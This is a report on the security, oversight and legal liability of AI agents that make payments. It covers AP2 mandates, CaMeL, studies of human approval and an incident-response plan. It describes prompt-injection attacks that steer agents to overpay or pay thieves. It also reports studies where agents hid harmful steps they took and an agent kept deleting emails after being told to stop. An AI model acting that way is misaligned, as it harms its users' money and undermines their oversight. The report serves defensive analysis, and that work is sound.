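A mandate can set limits for one particular task, unlike a bank's daily cap, which applies to every purchase. Google's AP2 has the most detailed public specification for mandates. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two linked mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one specific order.

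AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of gold limited-edition sneakers. Combined with the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*, a purchase in the buyer's absence would work like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. They allow one pair of these sneakers, from one shop, for up to $200. They also name the agent's own signing key and expire after an hour.
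2. The buyer reads the mandates on a "trusted surface", an approval screen run by ordinary software without a language model. The buyer confirms with a fingerprint or similar check, and the software signs.
3. The agent fills a cart. The shop returns a signed checkout listing the sneakers at $199 with a 30-day return period.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its text. If anyone changes the price or the item, the code no longer matches.
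5. The credential provider, such as the buyer's digital wallet, checks the signatures and compares the amount and the payee with the buyer's limits. It may involve the card network, which makes the same checks. It then issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks that the hash matches its current cart and that the order meets the buyer's limits on items and merchants. Then it requests the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

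When the buyer is present, the buyer approves the finished order, so the process is simpler and needs no open mandates. A shop that can't verify a limit can also ask an absent buyer to come back and approve the order.

Under the protocol, ordinary code must make all these checks, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else, so the checks still work when the shopping agent is fully deceived. If an attacker persuades the agent to buy a $900 watch from another shop, the wallet blocks the payment.

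### What a valid signature can't prove

The signatures in this example prove that someone approved the limits, that the agent's key signed the order and that nobody changed the order afterwards, but not that the agent made a good choice. Every signature was valid when an attack by Louck and colleagues steered agents to a more expensive product.

According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the buyer's limits keep the worst case "strictly bounded", but the size of the possible loss depends on how much choice the mandate leaves the agent. The sneaker mandate leaves it almost none, so a manipulated choice can hardly cost the buyer anything. If a mandate allows ten equally good pairs priced from $120 to $200, a manipulated choice can make the buyer overpay by up to $80. A buyer who wants the agent to find a bargain has to accept this risk, because a mandate for one product at one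 price is not much more flexible than autopay.

Some wishes don't fit the standard limits. The documentation gives the example of a buyer who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard limits cover things like items, merchants, amounts and dates, but not distance to a stage. Unless someone lists the acceptable seats in advance, a deceived agent could buy two bad seats for $1,000 and pass every check. Developers may define new types of limit, but a company that doesn't recognise a type has to treat the check as failed.

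The limit also depends on someone counting the orders. A deceived agent could sign several orders under the same open mandate. AP2 requires the agent to avoid this, but it allows wallets, card networks and payment processors to reject the extra orders without requiring them to. This is strange for a protocol that treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the agent signs five orders under a $200 mandate and nobody rejects the extra ones, the buyer could pay $1,000. The documentation suggests putting ordinary code between the model and its signing key, which is a good remedy, but each developer has to build it. For repeated purchases, a mandate can include a total budget, and the companies that check it then have to track what the agent has spent.

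An inconsistency in the documentation could also make a spending limit 100 times larger than intended. The documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, and the sneaker example uses 20000 for $200. But another example sets the maximum at 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars, and the budget limit has no stated unit. If one company writes a $200 limit in cents and another reads it in dollars, the limit becomes $20,000. The opposite mistake would do less damage, because it would turn $200 into $2 and block the purchase.

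A dishonest shop could also charge for something the buyer never allowed by skipping the check of the items before payment, which only the shop or a company working for it is required to make. The wallet and the card network receive the amount, the payee and the hash, but they don't need to receive the cart. The records would expose this in a dispute, but the limits on amount and payee are the only ones that somebody other than the seller enforces before payment.

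The buyer's signature can be weaker evidence of approval than it seems, because in one of the two arrangements that AP2 describes, the company behind the agent signs with its own key after the buyer approves. The shop then has to trust that company to show the buyer the right limits and to keep its key away from the model.

Debi and colleagues tested an earlier version of AP2 that used different names for the mandates. The new version still has the weakness they found, because the agent still reads the shop's text before it decides what to sign.

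### Is AP2 only a research proposal?

Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and the protocol now has a public specification, a software kit and working samples. Mao and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe it, as of early 2026, as a research proposal; they also say it lacks a widely adopted reference implementation. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, whose working groups will continue to standardise it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies how to use the mandates within the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for communication between shops and shopping agents.

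Their doubt about adoption may still be justified. A specification and an integration let shops use a protocol, but they don't show that many do. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of the new version to examine. The survey also describes AP2 as supporting escrow in a smart contract, but none of the five roles in the current specification is an escrow holder.

Mao and colleagues make a more consequential mistake about ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard. They say it enforces spending limits on the blockchain, but Gong correctly describes it as a set of agent registries. The registries cover identity, reputation and validation, and the proposal leaves payments outside its scope. Adopting ERC-8004 would therefore not cap an agent's spending. A firm that wants a cap would need a wallet whose own program refuses payments above a limit.

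### Card tokens, x402 and prepaid sessions

Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes are based on the same kind of token as ChatGPT Wallet. A stolen token is much less useful than a stolen card number because the network can tie the token to one agent and the customer can limit its use. Like AP2, the networks can check whether a payment is permitted but not whether the product was a sensible choice. The main advantage for the customer is that the networks already have a procedure for disputing a charge.

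x402 does much less before the payment. The agent asks a web service for something, the service replies with a price and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Nothing in this exchange limits how much an agent spends over a day, so the cap has to come from the wallet. That makes a wallet limit more important than it is with a card, because the payment is final. A developer can combine the two protocols, and AP2's samples include a purchase that uses its mandates with an x402 payment.

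The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe wrote with the blockchain company Tempo, offers a useful alternative for making many small payments. Mao and colleagues explain that an agent can open a session backed by money in escrow, then sign vouchers as it uses the service. If the agent deposits $20 and can't add more, it can lose only $20 in that session, even if it is deceived. MPP can also tie a payment to the exact contents of a request, so no one can reuse the payment for a different one. But neither feature shows whether the service was worth buying, and an agent that can open new sessions freely needs another cap.

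### The five-layer defence

No payment protocol addresses every way a loss can occur, so Mao and colleagues propose five layers of defence. The invented examples show how each layer might apply to agents that pay or trade.

1. Prompt and tool hygiene: software filters outside text, labels messages from other agents and checks where each tool came from. It might flag an email that contains instructions to the agent.
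2. Verified execution context: a separate check compares each proposed action with the current task. It might refuse to change a supplier's bank details while the agent is only supposed to pay an invoice.
3. Payment authorisation and custody: a program outside the model holds the key and enforces the spending rules. It refuses a $5,000 payment if the cap is $2,000.
4. Trust between agents: agents prove who they are, and those that judge other agents' work need a good reputation or a deposit they can lose. A seller can then less easily appoint an accomplice to approve worthless work.
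5. Market and compliance monitoring: software adds up many transactions and halts trading if the pattern looks dangerous. It might notice that an agent has overpaid by 0.3% every day for a month.

The layers complement each other. A cap in layer 3 limits the size of a theft but does not stop small daily overpayments, which layer 5 may catch. Layer 2 can stop a payment that is below the cap but unrelated to the task.

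Layer 3 still works even if the model is fully deceived, and so does layer 2 if it consists of fixed rules. If layer 2 relies on a second language model that reads the same email, the email may deceive both models. Layer 1 is the weakest, because an attacker needs to get only one message past the filter. Filters can also remove useful information. For example, Mao and colleagues note that a filter might delete a headline about a market "crash" as a suspected attack when the agent most needs to read it.

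Mao and colleagues rate filtering as low-cost, checking each action against a policy as high-cost, and having several models review a decision as very high-cost. They also call the policy check the most robust single defence. These ratings are judgements, because they haven't built or tested the five layers together. Layer 3 also needs correcting, because it relies partly on spending limits that they wrongly attribute to ERC-8004.

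### Can software recognise an attack?

Debi and colleagues recommend detectors that check a text for malicious instructions before a model reads it, such as PIGuard, DataSentinel, PromptArmor and MELON. They didn't test any of these against their own attacks on AP2.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested three of the four in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Both results can be correct, because the earlier tests mostly used fixed attacks, while a thief can rewrite a message until it works. A detector may therefore be worth having against careless attackers, but installing one doesn't justify raising a spending cap.

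Debi and colleagues' other recommendation, to have software outside the model check each sensitive action the model proposes, is more promising. For example, a rule that lets an agent open only the logged-in customer's records would block a request for someone else's data, however the attacker words it.

### Designs that separate the plan from the text

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that restricts an agent's actions rather than trying to recognise attacks. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of information came from and checks every action against a policy.

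Suppose an employee asks the imaginary firm's agent to pay the March invoice from a paper supplier. The first model writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and pays it. A hidden instruction in the invoice to empty the account may mislead the second model, but the program has no step for emptying the account. If the invoice contains a thief's account number, the policy still has to block the payment, for example by requiring the number to come from the firm's own supplier list.

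CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Its users would give up about one in twelve of the tasks that an undefended agent can do. "Provable" means that untrusted text can't cause an action that the policy forbids. If the policy allows payments to any account, the proof doesn't protect the money. AgentDojo's simple tools and blunt attacks make it an easier test than a real accounts department, and CaMeL's lead author helped to create it.

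A plan written in advance is harder to follow on a web page that keeps changing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that click through ordinary computer programs. The first model writes a plan with branches for what might appear on the screen. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones, a much larger loss than in AgentDojo.

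The study also identifies an attack that this design doesn't prevent by itself. An attacker can change what appears on the screen to steer the agent into a branch that the plan permits but that doesn't suit the situation. A shopping agent has the same problem if its plan is "compare these shoes and buy the best pair", because the comparison has to use what the sellers write. CaMeL's design can prevent a seller's text from adding a second purchase, but it can't verify that the cheaper shoe is last year's model.

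These designs are therefore more useful for paying known suppliers than for shopping. The invoice agent needs only a few facts from outside, and the firm can check most of them against its own records. A shopping agent depends on outside facts for its main decision, so its owner still needs a spending cap.

### Should banks let agents in?

The banks that found outside agents in customers' accounts have good reason to object to shared passwords. When an agent logs in as the customer, the bank can't tell the two apart, so it can't give the agent a lower cap or a shorter payee list. Nearly all the limits described above then stop applying, and a deceived agent can do whatever the customer could. Blocking these logins is fair if the agent has no safe way to pay, because the customer can still log in personally.

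Supporters of access reply that customers chose these agents and should be able to delegate their own banking. They can also point out that banks have a commercial interest in keeping agents away from customers' idle cash. Blocking agents may make them harder to supervise, because a bank can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself but may let through one that imitates a person. A strict ban therefore rewards developers who disguise their agents.

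Read-only access, the compromise David Sacks proposed, would resolve more of this dispute than it first appears to. An agent with read-only access could still recommend a better account for a household's spare cash, and the customer would earn the same extra interest after making one transfer by hand. Banks could therefore still object on commercial grounds, but their strongest security objection wouldn't apply. However, read-only access removes most of the benefit of an agent that is supposed to pay 20 bills a month.

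Britain has a precedent for giving an agent more than read-only access to a bank account but less than full control. Since 2022, its largest banks have had to support variable recurring payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts. The customer approves an outside company once, with a maximum per payment and per period, and never gives it the bank password. The bank enforces the limits, and the customer can withdraw the permission. The limits apply whatever kind of software requests the payment, though the system wasn't designed for language models.

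A US bank could offer agents something similar, with a separate login, a list of payees and a low monthly cap. It would then have a much stronger case for blocking agents that use the customer's password. Without this alternative, some customers will probably keep sharing their passwords, and the bank may not recognise every agent that uses one.

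## How should people supervise an agent and recover from its errors?

A spending cap works when nobody is watching, but it lets through any wrong payment below the limit. Somebody has to notice those payments, preferably before the money leaves the account.

### Should a person approve every payment?

Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, wants a person to authorise any money leaving an account. He told CNBC in October 2026 that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure this, IBTimes UK reported. The bank also wants customers to be able to trace funds that an agent moved, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of Wealth.com, gave the main argument for approval in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, which is that a wire transfer can't be undone.

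Moynihan holds his bank's own AI to a similar standard, saying in American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'* that a human has to be in the loop for anything that takes real judgment. The bank also has a commercial reason to favour an approval step, because it would slow down agents that move idle deposits to better-paying accounts.

In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told central bankers that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be ...". She suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) described this as a potential shift for the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

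The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Moynihan was talking about payments and Breeden about every action. A household that pays 20 bills a month can approve each one, but nobody can approve thousands of tiny payments for data each day, or a trade that has to happen within a second.

### Do people read what they approve?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. One group had to decide whether to allow each action, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. They clearly did not approve everything blindly, but they allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, along with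 94% of the necessary ones.

Another group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often people in each group approved the seven unrequested actions when the software asked them.

| Unrequested action | Every action needed approval | Participant's own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
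| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Participants were about as willing to approve a permanent deletion as a $12 purchase, and raising the price to $25 made almost no difference. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller may well want insurance. Participants also weren't spending their own money, and people may check a charge more carefully when they are.

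The standing rules protected people less than approving each action did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. People who had chosen "never" didn't see these prompts, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with, but that explains only part of the difference. For the travel insurance, 19 of the 31 people with an "ask" rule approved it. Even if the other four members of the group had refused, the approval rate would be 54%, still well above 35%.

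In a third group, a model handled eight routine actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so seeing fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. But even the full set of 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had allowed all actions without prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. At eight seconds each, 300 prompts would take 40 minutes. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

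*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A product that relaxes its checks after 50 approvals may therefore give more authority to an agent whose user has stopped reading its requests.

People who review an agent's work can still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some of the faulty code passed the automatic checks, as a forged invoice can. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time spent is a better sign of a careful review than confidence.

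A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Feedback may help more. Participants caught 28% of hidden errors before seeing the results of their first three tasks and 51% afterward, though practice could also explain the improvement. A firm could give payment reviewers similar feedback by occasionally adding a harmless fake invoice to the queue and telling them whether they caught it.

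### Which payments are worth a question?

Asking about every payment wastes attention on the safe ones. A payment is worth asking about if

> chance it is wrong × amount that won't come back × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review

Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour. An eight-second look costs about 7 cents and catches 60% of errors, while a two-minute check against the firm's own records costs $1 and catches 90%. All the figures except the eight seconds are invented, though the 60% is close to what Yan's participants managed. The quick look and the careful check are then worthwhile above these amounts:

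| Payment | Chance it is wrong | Share lost for good | Quick look pays off above | Careful check beats a quick look above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment to a known payee | 0.1% | 20% | $556 | $15,556 |
| Irreversible payment to a known payee | 0.1% | 100% | $111 | $3,111 |
| Irreversible payment to a new payee | 2% | 100% | $6 | $156 |

In this example, whether the payee is new matters more than the amount. A $200 transfer to a stranger deserves a careful check, but the firm can let through a $500 card payment to its usual paper supplier. A thief who learns the thresholds will stay below them, so the firm should also check when several small payments to the same new payee add up to a large one.

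*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. This seems sensible, since Yan's participants worried little about a permanent deletion. But software would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and Yan's classifier would have missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule was supposed to block. Payments are easier to classify because the payment tool has data on which rail it is using. The tool should also write the prompt, since a deceived agent may write a misleading one.

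Requiring approval is also a weaker safeguard if the agent can repeat a refused request. If each request for the lounge pass had an independent 32% chance of approval, an agent that asked three times would have a 69% chance of at least one approval. A refusal should therefore block the same request for a while.

### Monitoring after the payment

When nobody approves a payment in advance, an alert can at least help someone stop the agent sooner. The alert has to come from the bank or the payment tool, because agents can't be relied on to report their own mistakes. *SEAM* (2026) describes tests in which agents often completed a harmful step even after opening the page with the fact that should have stopped them. In every set of results, agents that took the harmful step failed to report it at least 20 times as often as they told the user.

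An alert on each payment works for a $5,000 transfer to a stranger, but not for small daily overpayments. To catch those, software has to compare each price with an independent one and keep a running total of the differences. If honest prices vary around the comparison price with a standard deviation of σ, and the agent overpays by b on average, the overpayment stands out by three standard errors after about

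> n = (3 × σ / b)² purchases

In the earlier example, an agent buys $10,000 of a token every day at a price 0.3% too high. If prices normally vary by 2%, the monitor needs 400 purchases to detect the overpayment reliably, and by then the agent has overpaid by about $12,000. A better comparison price that reduces the variation to 1% would cut this to 100 purchases and a loss of about $3,000. A lower alarm threshold would also catch the loss sooner, but it would cause more false alarms.

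Banks have monitored payments for decades, but they trained their fraud models largely on people's habits. A typical model uses the device, location, time of day and sometimes how the customer types, so a legitimate agent working at 3 a.m. from a data centre looks fraudulent. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* reported that banks sometimes flag agents' payments as unauthorised and lock customers out of their accounts.

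A bank can also mistakenly approve a fraudulent payment from an authorized agent, which is harder to notice. Callsign's *agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack cant see it* describes a scammer persuading a customer to have an agent make a payment. The agent has standing permission and passes every check. If the customer made the transfer, the bank might detect them hesitating or staying on the phone while typing, but an agent's payment leaves it no human session to inspect. Callsign sells fraud detection and doesn't show how often this happens, though the gap it describes is plausible.

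False alarms also wear out the staff who investigate them. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, and a model flags 90% of the bad payments and 1% of the good ones. About one alarm in 12 would be real. If agents' unusual behaviour raised the false-alarm rate to 5%, only about one in 57 would be real, and investigators would probably start closing cases without much thought. A separate login for agents would let a bank compare an agent's activity with its own history instead of its owner's.

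### What a useful record contains

Gong lists what a market needs to know after an agent acts: who authorised the action, under what mandate, with which counterparty, whether the service arrived and how to reconstruct events. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026) recommends logging an agent's prompts, decisions and actions. The company sells security monitoring, but this advice doesn't require its products. For the imaginary firm that paid a forged invoice, a useful record would contain five things:

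| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Pay this week's invoices" | Whether the firm asked for the payment |
| What the agent read | The forged email, with its sender and time | Whether someone deceived the agent |
| The mandate | Known suppliers only, up to $2,000 | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| The payment | $1,800, the account number and the time | Where to look for the money |
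| The receipt | The bank's confirmation and the delivery note | Whether the right party got paid and delivered |

Most payment systems already keep the last two. The second is the easiest to lose, because web pages change and people delete suspicious emails. It was also missing from the public accounts of the aixbt case. The agent's own explanation can't replace the record. Software outside the agent should write the record where the agent can't edit it. The firm should restrict who can read it, since it will contain private messages and account numbers.

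### The first day after a failure

The banks' plans for responding to trouble caused by an agent include shutting accounts quickly and reopening them after the incident, according to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. The article doesn't detail the steps, but a smaller firm can base its own plan on how fast each kind of damage grows.

Suppose the imaginary firm discovers at 9 a.m. that its agent has been paying a thief and has posted on the firm's website that the real supplier has gone out of business. The firm should act before it understands the cause, because at the earlier rate of $60,000 an hour, a ten-minute discussion could cost $10,000.

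1. Revoke access. An employee cancels the agent's login, tokens and signing rights at the bank and in the payment tool. A new password may not be enough, because a connected app can hold its own token. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough either. The agent that deleted a safety researcher's emails kept going after she told it to stop, as Yan notes.
2. Freeze payments. Transfers that the agent has already scheduled can still go out after it loses access, so the firm cancels them or asks the bank to hold them.
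3. Preserve records. Someone copies the logs, the agent's stored memory, the forged email and the false post before anyone resets the agent or cleans up.
4. Reverse what can be reversed. The firm calls the bank about wires and instant transfers first, because a thief can move that money within hours. Card disputes usually have deadlines of weeks or months. If the agent deleted data, the firm checks its backups, whatever the agent says about them.
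5. Tell those affected. The supplier needs to know why its money hasn't arrived and that somebody is impersonating it. If personal data leaked, this step may be a legal duty. In the EU and the UK, a firm must normally report a breach that puts people at risk to the data protection regulator within 72 hours of learning of it.
6. Correct false statements. The firm publishes the correction where the false post appeared and sends it to anyone who repeated the claim. Quietly deleting the post would leave the supplier to deal with customers who have already read it.

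The last two steps may have to start earlier if the false post is doing more damage than the payments. Steps 1 and 2 are easier if the firm already has a stop button. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* mentions that the broker Robinhood's accounts for agents keep the agent's funds separate and include a stop button. It also reports advice that banks route all agents through one controlled "choke point", where a bank could stop them together. Stopping a trading agent may leave its owner with a falling investment, so the plan should name a person who can close the position.

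Reopening too late can also do harm, because a customer who can't use a frozen account may miss a rent payment. Breeden asks whether banks need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions in a cyber incident, and cites Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme as a model. For a household, a second account that the agent has never had access to serves much the same purpose.

An agent can try to repair the damage itself, but a person should check the repair against the bank statement before giving the agent its access back. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studied such repairs by having 30 people each judge how agents handled ten situations in which an agent had already done harm, such as sending a spam email. Such ratings can show which repairs people prefer, but the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* trusted a lot of faulty work that looked complete.

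### Official guidance, and what is compulsory

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, comes closest to a full answer on supervision. It recommends that firms require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and regularly check that approvers still notice problems. The 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, track what agents do and restrict their behaviour. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever software a broker uses.

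Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concentrates on attacks. In December 2025, it warned that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds and to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. It is more sceptical of the model than the other two, and its approach is closer to that of the security researchers who put their controls outside the model.

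| Recommendation | Official source | Duty or advice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval for risky actions | Singapore, FINRA | Advice | In Yan's simulation, people blocked about 60% of unrequested actions |
| Checking that reviewers notice errors | Singapore | Advice | Programmers caught more errors after feedback, though practice may explain it |
| Records of what the agent did | FINRA, the Cyber Security Centre | Partly a duty for US brokers, otherwise mostly advice | No test in the studies above |
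| Limits outside the model | The Cyber Security Centre | Mostly advice, though US brokers with direct market access must have financial limits on orders | Designs such as CaMeL passed benchmark tests |

None of these studies tested emergency stops or recovery plans with real payments. A firm can get some of this evidence by rehearsing its own plan and timing how long it takes to revoke the agent's access.

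Few of these duties were written with agents in mind. The Consumer Bankers Association noted in January 2026 that US federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Mother Jones that some states require AI companies to write and follow a safety plan, but that very few of the firms using AI know how to test it well. In Britain, the Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents. Breeden's list of unsettled questions includes how a customer can securely consent to many transactions at once, which matters a great deal if nobody approves each one.

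## Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

Suppose a customer gives an agent access to her money and tells it to spend up to $500 on a laptop, and it spends $5,000. Her loss depends on why the agent overspent and how it paid. The table gives her likely loss in the United States, before any refund from the shop.

| Cause | Debit card or bank account | Credit card | Stablecoins from her own wallet |
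|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the limit | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a thief | $50 or $5,000 | $50 or less, or $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A thief steals the password or card number and uses it | $50 if she reports it promptly | $0 for an online order | $5,000 |

The rules directly determine who pays when someone steals credentials. They are less clear about losses from misreading or hidden text, because regulators wrote them for people who lend each other cards. The predicted outcome for misreading is reasonable, but the hidden-text cases could go either way.

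### Debit cards and bank accounts

Regulation E, a US federal rule, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from personal accounts. Under *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), a customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it is liable for at most $50. After that the limit is $500. A customer who goes more than 60 days without reporting an unauthorised transfer shown on a statement is also liable for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

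The Consumer Bankers Association describes liability after 60 days as uncapped, which makes the rule sound harsher than it is, because losses from before then remain capped. If a thief takes $5,000 in March and another $2,000 after the 60 days end, the customer may lose all of the $2,000 but no more than $500 of the $5,000.

The caps apply only to unauthorised transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or password. If a relative or co-worker with permission to use a card exceeds that permission, the consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank that the permission has ended.

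A court that treated the agent like the co-worker would make the customer pay the whole $5,000. She could object that the exception applies only to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and that software is neither. But a transfer counts as unauthorised only if a "person" other than the customer initiated it, so the bank can argue that she made the payment herself, using the agent as she would use a browser. If the person is the company that runs the agent, the exception applies again because she gave that company access.

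A customer's best argument against a $5,000 charge is probably that she never gave the company the means to spend that much. If she gave it a token with a $500 limit and the payment went through anyway, whoever should have enforced the limit failed. She can't make that argument if she typed "up to $500" into a chat and handed over her bank password.

Keeping the laptop would weaken her claim further, because she would have benefited from the payment. The Consumer Bankers Association wrongly lists a benefit to the consumer among the things that restore her protection, when under the regulation a benefit removes it.

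A call to the bank can change who pays for later transfers. Suppose the agent spends the $5,000 in ten payments of $500, and after the fourth payment, the customer tells the bank that the agent may no longer use her account. She is probably liable for the first $2,000, but the remaining $3,000 should count as unauthorised. Telling only the agent or its developer wouldn't have this effect.

### Credit cards

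Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. The commentary in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* contains nearly the same exception for a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority the cardholder gave them. It also says the cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders goods online using only the card number and security code, so the table shows $0 for a stolen card number.

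The card rule has a broader test of authority than Regulation E. It treats a use as authorised if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which state law usually defines. A user has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct gives the seller good reason to believe that the user may act for her. A seller that receives a valid token from an agent the cardholder set up has such a reason, even if she privately told the agent to spend no more than $500.

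Courts have also interpreted "benefit" broadly. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case, *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He couldn't claim the use was unauthorised, even though another person may have made the purchases, because he benefited from the arrangement.

The statute, as published by GovInfo, puts the burden of proof on the card issuer, which must investigate before it makes the cardholder pay. But some of the evidence the CFPB suggests checking would mislead an investigator here, such as whether the goods went to the cardholder's home and whether she normally shops at that store. An agent that misreads a price limit will usually still order from a familiar shop and have the laptop delivered to the right address.

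The card networks promise that cardholders won't be liable for unauthorised payments, but this doesn't cover a payment that counts as authorised. A cardholder can also dispute goods that never arrive or don't match the order. In the misreading case, the shop delivered the $5,000 laptop that the agent ordered, so the customer has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

### When a thief deceives the agent

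Under both regulations, a payment is unauthorised if the thief got the card from the consumer through fraud. If hidden text on a web page makes the agent reveal the card number, and the thief then uses the number himself, the consumer has a strong claim because she never gave him the card.

If the same text makes the agent send the money itself, the thief never holds the card. The bank can argue that the payment came from the agent, which had her permission to pay. She can reply that the thief initiated the payment without her authority, using the agent as his tool. I find her argument better because the exception is meant to make people answer for those they chose to trust, and she didn't choose the thief. But the bank could reasonably reply that she chose an agent that strangers can control. Two nearly identical attacks could therefore cost her $50 or $5,000, depending on whether the agent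 leaked the card number or made the payment.

With a credit card, who bears the loss also depends on who received the money. A shop that planted the hidden text can't claim that it honestly believed the agent had authority. But if a thief's hidden text makes the agent buy $5,000 of gift cards from an honest shop, the shop has no reason to doubt the order. The agent may well have had apparent authority, so the cardholder may have to pay.

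### Stablecoins and business accounts

When a customer pays in stablecoins from a wallet whose key she controls, no institution has duties under Regulation E, which covers those that hold a consumer's account or provide a transfer service. A wallet held by an exchange might be covered, but in May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a proposal that would have clarified this. The cheapest payment method may have the fewest protections, so an agent that looks for low fees could give up its owner's right to a refund without her noticing.

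Regulation E covers only personal accounts, so it doesn't protect the imaginary firm that pays its suppliers through an agent either. US commercial law generally leaves the loss with a business customer if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on. Paying by credit card gives the firm more protection because the $50 cap also applies to organisations, but a company whose employees hold ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to higher liability.

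### What the banks' new terms change

Citi added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement in November 2026 (Citi, 2026). If a customer gives an agent her login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, including errors and actions that conflict with her instructions. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent had authority. It defines an agent as software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for the customer, a definition broad enough to include a simple budgeting script.

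Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary of terms that took effect on 24 November, is milder. Requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated" as the customer's own, and the bank may block some tools. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for what their human delegates did, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". But the bank gave those delegates their own usernames and could limit them to viewing the account. A customer whose agent logs in with her password takes on the same risks as she would with a delegate, without those controls.

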